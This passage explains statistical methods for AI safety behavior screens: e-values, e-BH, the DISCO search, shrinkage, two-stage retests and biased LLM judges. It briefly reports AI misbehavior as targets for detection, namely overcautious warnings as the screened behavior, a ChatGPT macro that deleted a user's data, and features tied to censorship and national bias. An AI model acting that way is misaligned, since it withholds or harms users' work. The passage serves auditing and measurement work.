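All these guarantees assume that the auditor built the tree without looking at the warnings. Otherwise the auditor is using the same data to build the tree and to test it, as with clusters built from the responses. In a screen of 5,000 null clusters, an auditor who put the 50 clusters with the most warnings into one topic would get a topic with a warning rate of about 24% and a p-value of practically zero.

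Bogomolov and colleagues note that in genetic data, researchers can sensibly put either DNA variants or genes at the top of the tree, depending on what they want to discover. An auditor could likewise group clusters by subject, language or type of user, but has to choose one tree before seeing the results, just as they have to choose the clustering beforehand.

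## Can the screen decide as it runs which clusters to sample further?

In the running example, the auditor uses 98% of the 200,000 prompts on null clusters. It would take fewer prompts to give every cluster a few, drop the clusters that look ordinary, and keep sampling the promising ones. The auditor can do a little of this by splitting the prompts and fixing the plan in advance. But ordinary p-values aren't valid if the auditor decides along the way how long to continue.

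### Sampling until the test passes

Suppose the auditor tests a cluster after 40 prompts. If the p-value is above 0.05, the auditor adds another 40, tests all the prompts so far, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. A null cluster then has up to ten chances to be flagged. Under the normal approximation, the probability that it is flagged is about 8% within two rounds, 13% within five and 17% within ten. In a screen of 5,000 null clusters, ten rounds would raise the expected number of false flags from 250 to about 860. Without a limit on the number of rounds, every null cluster would eventually be flagged, because its z-score would cross any fixed cutoff by chance.

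A p-value is valid when the sample size doesn't depend on the results. Here it does, because the screen keeps sampling a cluster if the early results are weak and stops sooner if they happen to be strong by chance.

Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. *Safe Testing* (2019) distinguishes it from optional continuation, in which the analyst decides whether to collect another batch of data only after completing the current one. A screen that adds prompts in rounds needs a measure of evidence that remains valid under at least optional continuation.

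### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) interprets e-values as the results of bets. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the cluster is null, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If the dollar grows to 100 dollars, either the auditor was very lucky or the claim is false.

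In the running example, the auditor can bet on each response. At a base rate of 10%, the fair odds on a warning are nine to one. Suppose the auditor always stakes two ninths of the current capital on a warning. A warning then triples the capital, and a response without one reduces it to 7/9. In a cluster exactly at the base rate, the average factor is

0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · 7/9 = 1

so the auditor can't expect to gain. At a lower rate, the auditor loses on average. With four warnings in 40 responses, the dollar shrinks to about one cent. With nine it grows to about 8 dollars, and with twelve to about 467. These stakes suit a true rate of 30%, because 3 and 7/9 are the ratios of the probabilities under a 30% and a 10% rate. The final capital is therefore a likelihood ratio, a much older measure of evidence.

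If the auditor continues with fresh responses, the capital carries over, so the e-values of successive rounds multiply. The product is still an e-value if each round's e-value averages at most 1 given everything before it. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a null cluster's capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor testing one cluster can therefore check after every response and stop as soon as the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false flag. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) notes that this guarantee covers even the most aggressive rule, continuing until the capital reaches the threshold or the sampling budget runs out. According to *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026), the approach goes back to early work by Abraham Wald and by Herbert Robbins and colleagues.

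The condition on successive rounds fails if the new prompts share templates with the old ones, because the same chance result may then count as evidence twice. When the dependence between rounds is unknown, the auditor can average the e-values instead of multiplying them, which Vovk and Wang show is always valid. But averaging two e-values of 10 gives only 10, rather than the 100 that multiplying would give.

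### Converting p-values

If the auditor already has a test that gives p-values, a function called a calibrator turns them into e-values. A common family is

e = κ · p^(κ−1)

with κ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and p is uniformly distributed, the average of e is the integral of κ · p^(κ−1) from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1. A smaller κ means a more aggressive bet. With κ = 0.1, a round with p = 0.001 multiplies the capital by about 50, and two such rounds multiply it by about 2,500. Any round with a p-value above about 0.08 loses money, and p = 0.5 leaves only 19 cents of each dollar.

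Converting a p-value to an e-value loses evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example with another calibrator, in which a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of only 1/9. In the running example, 12 warnings out of 40 give p ≈ 0.0004, which becomes an e-value of about 120 at κ = 0.1. Even the best κ, chosen after the fact, would give only about 123, while betting directly on a 30% rate gives 467. It is therefore better for an auditor to bet directly on the responses when possible.

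### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. For m clusters and an FDR level q, their e-BH procedure works as follows:

1. Rank the e-values from the largest to the smallest.
2. Compare the k-th largest with m/(q·k).
3. Find the largest k whose e-value reaches this threshold, and flag the k clusters with the largest e-values. If none does, flag nothing.

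This is the same as running BH on the reciprocals 1/e. But e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the clusters, and the proof is shorter than the one for BH. Wang gives it in a few lines. If e-BH flags R clusters, every flagged cluster i has an e-value of at least m/(q·R), so

1/R ≤ q · eᵢ / m

Each flagged null cluster adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Replacing 1/R with the larger quantity, and adding the null clusters that weren't flagged, gives

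FDP ≤ (q/m) · Σ eᵢ, summed over all null clusters

Each of the m₀ terms averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most (m₀/m) · q. The proof doesn't need independence, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the FDR is still at most q if the averages of the null e-values add up to at most m, even if some of those averages exceed 1.

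If the auditor moves prompts from one cluster to another based on the results so far, the clusters' e-values depend on one another in complicated ways. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites a result by Xu, Wang and Ramdas showing that the auditor can still stop at any time, for any reason based on the data, and control the FDR by running e-BH on the current capital of every cluster.

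With e-values, unlike p-values, the auditor may also edit the list of flagged clusters. The proof uses only the fact that every flagged e-value is at least m/(q·R), so any list of R clusters that meets this condition is valid, however it was chosen. The auditor could, for example, remove near-duplicates, provided the remaining clusters reach the higher threshold for the shorter list.

Small errors in the e-values raise the bound on the FDR only slightly. Wang and Ramdas show that if null e-values average up to 1 + ε, the FDR is at most q · (1 + ε), and they know of no comparably simple result for BH. But ε can grow quickly when bets multiply. If the auditor measured the base rate slightly too low and the true rate in null clusters is 11%, each response multiplies the capital by 1.022 on average. After 40 responses the average capital is 2.4, and the bound on the FDR rises from 5% to 12%.

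### What the guarantee costs

To flag 50 of 5,000 clusters at q = 0.05, e-BH needs e-values of at least 5,000 / (0.05 · 50) = 2,000. With κ = 0.1, an e-value of 2,000 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002. BH would flag the same number of clusters with p-values up to 0.0005, a threshold about 30 times as large.

If every cluster gets 40 prompts, this strictness makes e-BH miss many real clusters. In the running example, e-BH on converted p-values needs 15 warnings and finds about 19 of the 100 real clusters, no more than Bonferroni's correction. With direct bets on a 30% rate, e-BH needs 14 warnings and finds about 30, as many as the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, while BH finds 56. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH on converted p-values is typically no more powerful than BH. They offer a partial remedy called boosting, which multiplies the e-values by a factor before e-BH if their distribution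 under the null hypothesis is known. In standard examples the factor is between 1.3 and 10. Still, an auditor with a fixed sample and valid p-values has little reason to use e-values unless the clusters depend on one another in some unusual way.

An auditor who can choose where to sample as the screen runs can find far more real clusters than BH did, with about half the prompts. Suppose the auditor bets on one response at a time, drops a cluster when its capital falls below 10 cents, and stops with a success when it reaches 2,000 dollars. A null cluster then uses about 21 prompts on average and a real one about 47, so the whole screen uses about 108,000 prompts instead of 200,000. About 91 of the 100 real clusters reach 2,000 dollars, along with one or two null ones. Since more than 50 clusters reach that level, e-BH at 0.05 flags all of them.

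This example is favorable because the auditor bets on exactly the right rate. With the same stakes, a bet on a cluster with a true rate of 20% gains so slowly that the auditor would drop the cluster more often than not. Spreading the initial dollar over bets on several rates reduces this risk but is somewhat slower. The auditor also needs fresh prompts for each promising cluster. Prompts from real use may run out, and prompts written by a language model may repeat the same few templates.

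### When the number of tests depends on the results

The e-BH procedure requires a value for m. In a screen of fixed clusters, m is 5,000, including the clusters that the auditor drops early. But some searches have no fixed list, because a language model proposes a hypothesis about the target model, tests it, and then proposes another. In these searches, setting m to the number of hypotheses tested by the end can break the guarantee.

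Suppose a search tests up to 30 hypotheses, all null, and stops at the first nonzero e-value. The k-th hypothesis has an e-value of k/0.05 with probability 0.05/k and 0 otherwise. These e-values are valid because each has an expected value of 1. If the search stops at a nonzero e-value after k tests, that value is just large enough for e-BH at level 0.05 to reject the hypothesis. The chance of such a rejection is about 18%, so the FDR is about 18% instead of 5%. The FDR is inflated because the stopping rule keeps the number of tests small exactly when a null hypothesis has a large e-value.

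The safe solution is to fix an upper limit K_max on the number of hypotheses in advance and run e-BH as if the search had tested that many. If the limit is 30 and the search tests only ten, each hypothesis needs three times as much evidence as it would under a limit of ten.

### How DISCO hides its results from itself

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) to use K, the number of hypotheses actually tested. A language model drives the search, and the version with the full guarantee proceeds in rounds:

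1. The selector, a language model whose conversation history is cleared before each round, either returns to an earlier hypothesis or proposes a new one, such as "the model writes longer recipes for this dish in French than in English".
2. Before a new hypothesis gets its first queries, a language model chooses the statistical test and the baseline. The choice stays fixed in later rounds.
3. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of new queries. It receives the hypothesis and a list of earlier queries to avoid, but no results.
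4. The target model answers, a judge evaluates the answers, and the test gives a p-value. DISCO converts it with κ · p^(κ−1) and multiplies the hypothesis's capital by the result.
5. The selector learns only which of a few coarse bins the capital now falls into, for example "weak", "moderate" or "strong" evidence.
6. DISCO freezes a hypothesis when its capital reaches a limit e_max or after n_max rounds, and never tests it again.
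7. When the query budget runs out, DISCO runs e-BH on the K hypotheses tested, at an adjusted level.

The guarantee requires four assumptions. The limits e_max and n_max must be fixed in advance. The bins must also be fixed, and the selector must receive no other information about the target's outputs. The p-values of a true null hypothesis must have a known distribution, which the team ensures by randomizing p-values that come from counts. Finally, the target's answer to a given query must not depend on anything that happened earlier, which holds for a model that doesn't change or keep memory between queries.

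The bins break the link that the all-or-nothing bets exploited. The selector can't react to a null hypothesis's exact capital, so within a bin that capital is independent of how many other hypotheses the search goes on to test. The proof then separates two cases. If the capital of some null hypothesis reaches e_max, the proof assumes the worst, a list that is entirely false. Otherwise it treats K as if it had been fixed and repeats the argument for e-BH. With two bins, below and above e_max, this gives a bound that holds before the search starts:

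FDR ≤ q · E_A + K_max · P_H

P_H is the probability that a null hypothesis reaches e_max within n_max rounds. E_A is the average capital of a null hypothesis that hasn't reached e_max, measured in the round when this average is highest. Both come from simulation.

After a search, a tighter bound is available because the auditor knows how many rounds each hypothesis received. Let E_A(n) be the average capital of a null hypothesis that has stayed below e_max for n rounds, and define

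ε = (1/K) · Σ E_A(nᵢ), summed over the hypotheses that stayed below e_max

δ = K · P_H

The probability that no null hypothesis reaches e_max is at least 1 minus the average of δ. When none does, the average false discovery proportion is at most q · ε. DISCO can therefore run e-BH at level q/ε, which is looser than q whenever ε is below 1.

For at most 30 hypotheses at q = 0.05, with κ = 0.5, e_max = 200 and three rounds, P_H is 0.00006 and DISCO's advance bound is 0.052, only slightly above q. But the term K_max · P_H grows with the number of hypotheses, and with the same settings and 5,000 hypotheses it alone would be 0.30. Another of the published settings has P_H = 0.0026, which would make the term 13 and the bound meaningless. A larger e_max would help, but a screen of fixed clusters doesn't need DISCO's device, since its m is known from the start. The auditor can look at every result,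 sample wherever it seems useful, and run plain e-BH on 5,000 clusters.

### Searches by language models, with and without correction

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with other methods on five tasks, two with text and three with images. Besides recipe length and cat color, the tasks cover when a model answers without hedging words, when an image generator draws people as right-handed, and when it correctly completes the mirror image of a pattern. Each search had 400 to 900 queries and a target FDR of 0.1. Madras and colleagues counted a reported hypothesis as verified if its p-value on 100 fresh queries was below 0.05. They estimated the FDR with Storey's method.

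In the tables, the estimated FDRs of the five uncorrected searches vary more widely than the main text's range of 0.4 to 1. The best of the five, an "investigator agent" that keeps a research log and uses it to plan its next queries, averages 0.27 on the text tasks, 0.53 on the image tasks, and about 0.38 over all seven combinations of task and models. Another search had an estimated FDR of 0.08 in one of these combinations, so the FDR depends heavily on the task and models.

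Asking the target model about itself gave the worst results. In one run, an image generator's answers led to the claim that it correctly completes less than 90% of patterns that are dense, fragmented, or on dark backgrounds. On fresh queries, it succeeded in 99 of 100 cases. DISCO, by contrast, reported that another image generator often fails on many-branched snowflakes, and fresh queries confirmed this (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰).

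The team also added e-BH to the uncorrected searches. Half of the budget went to finding hypotheses and half to testing them. This lowered the estimated FDR sharply, but it also reduced the number of verified discoveries by 36% on average. The table compares one such search with three methods that bet round by round:

| Method | Verified, text | Estimated FDR, text | Verified, images | Estimated FDR, images |
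|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, uncorrected | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| e-BH with a fixed K_max | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Per-test rule, no FDR guarantee | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO found about 60% more verified patterns than the method with a fixed K_max. On the text tasks, the 95% intervals for the average (5.8 to 8.4 for DISCO and 3.1 to 5.7 for the fixed method) narrowly avoid overlapping. The gain was largest for hedging and handedness. On the mirror-image task, both methods found about one pattern per run.

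DISCO's figures average two versions, one whose selector received only three bins and one whose selector received the exact capital and details of the answers. The second version requires a different bound, which can become very loose. On the text tasks, the selector with more information found fewer verified patterns per run, 5.3 compared with 8.9. Most of this difference comes from the hedging task, so it may not carry over to others, but it suggests that hiding the detailed results from the selector loses few discoveries.

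The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the 0.1 target. The average value of δ was 0.041 on text tasks and 0.023 on image tasks, so the bound fails to apply in up to about 4% of text runs. If every discovery listed in those runs were false, the overall FDR could be about 0.14, though the estimated FDR was far lower.

### From thirty hypotheses to thousands

These searches were much smaller than a screen of thousands of clusters. With 900 queries in batches of 30, a search can test at most 30 hypotheses, and on the mirror-image task the limit was eight. About seven discoveries per run is good for that scale but is weak evidence about how the methods would perform in a full screen. The count may also include several versions of one finding, since the selector's instructions encourage generalizing from hypotheses that have already succeeded.

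A correct e-BH calculation didn't always keep the estimated FDR below the target. On the image tasks, asking the model about itself and then applying e-BH gave an average estimated FDR of 0.19. On the handedness task, four of the five searches with e-BH had estimates between 0.17 and 0.29. Madras and colleagues suspect that these searches sometimes produced hypotheses that weren't properly testable. If a hypothesis is vague, the queries written to verify it may test something slightly different from the queries that led to its discovery. The e-BH guarantee covers only the queries actually used. The team also warns that even a precise hypothesis may not hold for prompts written differently.

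The per-test rule in the last row of the table reports a hypothesis as soon as its capital reaches 10. This limits the chance of a false flag to 10% for each null hypothesis but doesn't control the FDR. The rule still did about as well as DISCO, probably because the language models proposed many true hypotheses. If 10 of 20 hypotheses are null, the rule reports at most one null hypothesis on average, along with up to ten true ones.

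In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the per-test rule exceeded its FDR target, while DISCO and the method with a fixed K_max stayed below theirs. A screen of 5,000 clusters resembles that simulation more than it resembles the search for cat colors. If 4,900 of the clusters are null, the per-test rule could flag up to 490 of them on average, along with at most 100 real ones.

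## Should a safety screen correct at all, and what should follow a flag?

Every correction for multiple testing avoids some false clusters but misses some real ones. In the running example, with 40 prompts per cluster, a screen without a correction finds 94 of the 100 real clusters, BH finds 56, and Bonferroni's correction finds 19. If one of the missed clusters contains a dangerous behavior, the auditor may regret having corrected.

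### The case against correcting

The best-known objection to corrections comes from epidemiology, where Rothman (1990) titled his paper *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls it the clearest statement of this view and notes that Rothman was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*.

Rothman points out that a test at the 0.05 level wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time, however many other tests the researcher runs. He describes a correction as insurance against false positives that also makes researchers miss more real associations. He also rejects the assumption he sees behind routine correction, that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He thinks scientists who are too reluctant to follow leads that may be wrong will miss important findings.

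This argument is stronger for a safety screen than for a journal article, because a flag is only a reason to look more closely. Replacing BH with the uncorrected cutoff of eight warnings adds about 38 real clusters and 203 null ones. If an analyst needs an hour to check a flag, finding each additional real cluster takes about six hours, which is reasonable if the behavior could harm users. But lowering the cutoff to seven warnings would add about three more real clusters and 280 more null ones, or about 90 hours of work for each real cluster.

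Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a screen built on this reasoning. The tool compares the internal activity of two language models with different architectures. It learns a dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns in that activity, and reserves separate parts of it for features that only one model uses. A single comparison can surface thousands of features, but only a small fraction may matter for safety. Anthropic therefore calls the tool a high-recall screen, meaning it should miss little even if it flags too much.

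In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of these 102 than two older methods did, but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits because an analyst can weed out false positives later. To do this, they selected worrying features from automatic descriptions, then amplified or suppressed each one to see whether the model's behavior changed.

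Two features stood out in a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Suppressing one in Qwen made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying the other in Llama made it assert American superiority. The first appeared in all five runs of the tool and the second in four. Three of the runs differed only in their random seed, and the other two reserved less of the dictionary for features unique to one model.

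These results show that the two features are not accidents of a single run, but not how many of the thousands of other features are false or how many real ones the tool misses. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three of the five runs, so a single run would miss such a feature about half the time.

### What an uncorrected list costs

Rothman is right about the error rate per test, but in the running example 98% of the clusters are null, so about two thirds of the flags at the 0.05 cutoff are false. His advice suits a study in which most of the associations tested are plausible. He also criticizes corrections for assuming that every null hypothesis is true. Andrew Frane replies that Bonferroni's correction limits the familywise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so an auditor can use it without believing that chance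 explains everything.

Checking a flag may take more than an hour. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 transcripts of AI agents attempting hacking exercises, many of them as long as a novel. If the clusters in the running example consisted of such transcripts, a reviewer who read all 205 false leads in full would read 8,200 transcripts, more than the institute's whole collection. Anthropic recommends its tool as a way to direct "limited safety resources".

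False leads also wear out the people who check them. A reviewer who has found nothing in the last ten clusters will probably read the eleventh less carefully, and a development team that has investigated several false alarms may ignore the next report. An uncorrected list can therefore also lead people to miss dangerous behaviors, because they don't examine its flags properly.

The list also can't support a public claim. If an auditor announced that a model was overcautious on 299 topics, the developer could reply that a model with no such habit would produce about 210 flags by chance. Even when the total is clearly too high to be due to chance, nobody can tell from the list which flags reflect real overcaution.

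### Shrinking the estimates

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, would replace corrections with a single model of all the clusters. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives in the usual sense than about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size.

Their multilevel model treats the true rates of all clusters as draws from one distribution, whose spread τ it estimates from the whole screen. It then applies to every cluster the shrinkage described earlier for flagged ones. When two clusters have the same standard error se, shrinkage multiplies the z-score of the difference between them by

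1 / √(1 + se²/τ²)

If the true rates hardly vary, this factor is close to zero and almost no difference looks significant. If they vary a lot, it is close to 1 and the model has little effect.

Gelman and colleagues tested a multilevel model on simulated data modeled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects differed little between schools. Without a correction, 7% of the comparisons between two schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. The chance of at least one significant result among the 28 comparisons fell from 47% to 5%. When they compared average test scores across US states, where real differences are large, the multilevel model supported more confident claims than an FDR correction did.

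The protection comes from the shrinkage, so giving raw rates a Bayesian interpretation is not enough. Gelman (2008) wrote on his blog that anyone who doesn't use this shrinkage, also called partial pooling, has to worry about multiple comparisons. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019) finds that even models with partial pooling "are not immune to issues of multiplicity".

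The method has two main assumptions. The first is that the clusters are exchangeable, meaning that the auditor has no reason in advance to expect a higher rate in one than in another. If medical topics naturally attract more warnings, the model has to include the subject as a predictor. The second concerns the shape of the distribution, which is normal in the standard version. Gelman and colleagues accept that FDR control may make particular sense in fields such as genetics, where researchers expect a few real effects among a vast number of zeros. The running example is of that kind, and a normal distribution fits it badly. The true rates have a mean of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, but every cluster is at either 10% or 30%:

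| Warnings (of 40) | Observed rate | Estimate, normal model | Estimate, correct two-group model | Chance that the cluster is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| 10 | 25% | 14% | 18% | 39% |
| 12 | 30% | 15% | 28% | 91% |
| 15 | 37.5% | 17% | 30% | over 99% |

The normal model would estimate a rate of 15% for a cluster with 12 warnings, although nine in ten such clusters have a true rate of 30%. The two-group model does much better, but here it is given the two rates and how common each one is, which a real auditor would have to estimate.

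Pooling can also make an unusual group look ordinary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a multilevel model to check whether truncating an evaluation changes its results in nine settings. Tested separately, six settings showed no meaningful effect and three were undecided. After pooling, all nine counted as showing no meaningful effect, though one required a margin four times as wide as planned. Pooling is reasonable if the settings are alike. In a safety screen, however, the cluster that matters may be unlike the rest, and if it is small, the model will pull it strongly toward the average. Shrinkage is therefore more useful for estimating the size of an effect than for deciding which clusters to ignore.

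### A lenient screen and a strict retest

An auditor who can collect fresh prompts can start with a lenient cutoff and still end with a reliable list:

1. Test all 5,000 clusters on 40 prompts each and flag those with at least eight warnings. This flags about 94 real clusters and 205 null ones, 299 in total.
2. Collect 100 fresh prompts for each flagged cluster, about 30,000 in all.
3. Test each cluster on its fresh responses alone, with Bonferroni's correction for 299 tests. The cutoff is 0.05/299 ≈ 0.00017, which a cluster reaches with 23 warnings out of 100.

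A cluster with a true rate of 30% passes the retest 95% of the time, so the screen confirms about 90 of the 100 real clusters. A null cluster passes about once in 9,000 retests, so the 205 null clusters add only 0.02 false findings on average. As with sample splitting, the correction has to cover only the clusters that the first stage picked, but here the auditor runs extra prompts only for those clusters.

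The same 230,000 queries, spread evenly, would give each cluster 46 prompts and find far fewer real clusters:

| Design | Queries | Real clusters found | Null clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 40 prompts, Bonferroni | 200,000 | 19 | 0.02 |
| One stage, 46 prompts, Bonferroni | 230,000 | 29 | 0.03 |
| One stage, 46 prompts, BH | 230,000 | 66 | 2.1 |
| Two stages, Bonferroni on the retests | 230,000 | 90 | 0.02 |
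| Two stages, BH on the retests | 230,000 | 94 | 2.1 |

Betting on one response at a time would find about as many real clusters with half the queries, but the two-stage design is simpler and doesn't require the auditor to guess the true rate. The two-stage design still misses weaker effects. A cluster with a true rate of 20% passes both stages only 15% of the time with Bonferroni's correction and 41% with BH. If it passes with Bonferroni's correction, its retest rate averages about 25%, so the retest doesn't completely eliminate the winner's curse.

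The first stage doesn't need valid p-values, because the guarantee depends only on the retests. If responses within each cluster had a correlation of 0.1, the first stage would flag about 850 null clusters instead of 205, and the retests would require more than 85,000 queries, but the final list would still be reliable if the retests were valid. Valid retests need fresh prompts from new templates and new conversations. The auditor also has to assign these prompts to clusters by the original clustering rule, because prompts written from a cluster's description would test the description instead of the cluster.

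### Mistakes that the judge repeats

Fresh prompts don't help if the judge is wrong about a topic in the same way every time. Suppose the true rate is π, the judge recognizes a share s of real warnings, and it sees a warning in a share f of the responses that contain none. The observed rate is then

π · s + (1 − π) · f

Suppose the judge is accurate on most topics, but on garden chemicals it mistakes ordinary dilution instructions for warnings in 20% of the responses that contain no warning. A true warning rate of 10% is then measured as 28%, and the cluster passes the retest nearly nine times in ten. A larger retest would repeat the error and pass the cluster even more often.

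*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge's reliability can depend on the topic. Six language models judged the same answers from GPT-4o mini, including on whether each one contained warnings or disclaimers. The study used 300 English queries about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 about violence and other overt harms. The judges' verdicts on warnings matched 82% of the time in the first group and 81% in the second. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.13 in the first group and 0.52 in the second. On whether an answer was safe overall, alpha was −0.04 in the first group and 0.60 in the second.

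The raw agreement was misleading because judges can agree often just by giving the most common verdict. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that alpha can be low or unstable when nearly all verdicts are the same. The study has no human labels, so it measures disagreement rather than error. Still, when judges contradict one another, at least one is wrong. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe.

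Other 2026 work supports this. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve kinds of bias and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several of them, though one of its examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now an older model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a model may format refusals differently from other answers, so a judge's reaction to style can be mistaken for a difference in safety.

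The easiest check is to read some of the responses. In the garden example, the judge is wrong about 18 of every 28 responses it marks, so a person who reads ten of them will almost certainly notice the problem. That person should also read some unmarked responses, since a judge that misses warnings can hide a real cluster. An auditor can also paraphrase or translate the responses and see whether the verdicts change, or use a second judge from another developer. But agreement alone doesn't show that a judge is right. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) notes that a judge can be consistent and still systematically biased.

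If people label some of the same responses as the judge, a regression can separate the judge's random noise from its bias. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes models that estimate how much stricter or more lenient each grader is, and whether this depends on the item. For a screen, the auditor would let the difference in strictness between the judge and the people vary by topic. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they don't show how biased real judges are.

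The auditor can then correct the rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average score by the average difference between human and judge scores on a labeled sample. If the judge's errors vary by topic, a single adjustment for the whole screen won't correct the garden cluster's rate, so the labels have to come from the flagged clusters.

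### Small effects, artificial prompts and rare behaviors

In a large cluster, even a trivial effect can pass a strict correction. If the base rate of warnings is 10%, a cluster of 10,000 prompts with a true rate of 12% would almost always pass Bonferroni's cutoff for 5,000 clusters, though few developers would care about two extra warnings per hundred answers. The auditor can decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. *Skewed Score* does this with a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects around zero that the analyst treats as negligible. For a 10% base rate, its suggested range runs from about 8.5% to 11.7%.

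Alternatively, the auditor can test whether the rate exceeds a value above the base rate, such as 15%. In the two-stage design, this would raise the required count from 23 warnings to 30 and cut the number of confirmed real clusters from 90 to about 51, because it is hard to show that an effect is large with only 100 prompts.

A screen's results also apply only to the prompts it contains. A language model asked to write questions about weedkillers may produce tidy, polite ones that real users would never send. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI searches real ChatGPT conversations instead. Judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens and ask whether ChatGPT caused it, then group the problems they find. Such conversations were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models.

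A screen of single prompts would miss some of these problems. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, which was harmless once but annoying by the eighth. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained about the lost data. But this method relies on users' reactions, so it can miss harm that leaves users content.

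A screen can miss rare behaviors even with a retest. If a behavior never occurs in 100 responses, its true rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence). If it occurs in none of the 200,000 responses, the upper limit is about 1.5 in 100,000. A service that gives ten million similar answers a day could still produce up to 150 instances in that time. No correction for multiple testing can lower that limit, so the auditor needs either more responses or prompts designed to provoke the behavior.

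### What to disclose

*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, another critique of corrections, recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they performed and why. A description alone is not enough for 5,000 tests, but readers need it even if the auditor also applies a correction. Sheahan's post, for example, reports differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and a footnote states that all results were significant at 0.05 and survived corrections for multiple comparisons. It doesn't specify the correction or the number of comparisons, so readers can't judge how demanding the test was.

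A report on a behavior screen should include:

- the number of clusters tested, including any the auditor dropped, and any other behaviors, clusterings or judge instructions the auditor tried;
- the rules fixed before the results were known, such as the cutoff of eight warnings and the size of the retest;
- the error rate that the correction controls, its level, and whether it covers clusters, topics or the whole report;
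- the unit of sampling (prompts, templates or conversations), with the number of independent units in each cluster and the estimated correlation within them;
- the retest results for all flagged clusters, including those that failed, with rates and intervals from the fresh responses alone;
- the judge's agreement with human labels in the flagged clusters;
- the results of running the same pipeline on two sets of responses from one model.

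A screen can find known differences between models and still report many false ones. Sheahan describes the match between the judges' findings and known differences between the GPT models as a strong sanity check. This match shows that the method can detect real differences, but measuring how often it reports false ones requires comparing a model with itself.

A single comparison of this kind can test the first stage. With valid p-values and a cutoff of 0.05, it should flag at most about 250 of 5,000 clusters, so 800 flags would indicate a serious problem, such as a judge that became stricter between the two sets. To save queries, the auditor could run the check on 500 clusters and expect no more than about 25 flags. Testing the final list takes more comparisons, because even if ten in a row produce no confirmed cluster, the true chance of a false finding could still be as high as 26%.

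This check also misses errors that affect both sets of responses equally. If a judge mislabels dilution instructions as warnings, it will do so in both sets, and the errors will cancel out. An odd template that raises the warning rate in both sets will go undetected for the same reason. Passing the check therefore doesn't remove the need for human labels or varied prompts, especially if the screen compares clusters with a fixed base rate instead of a second model.
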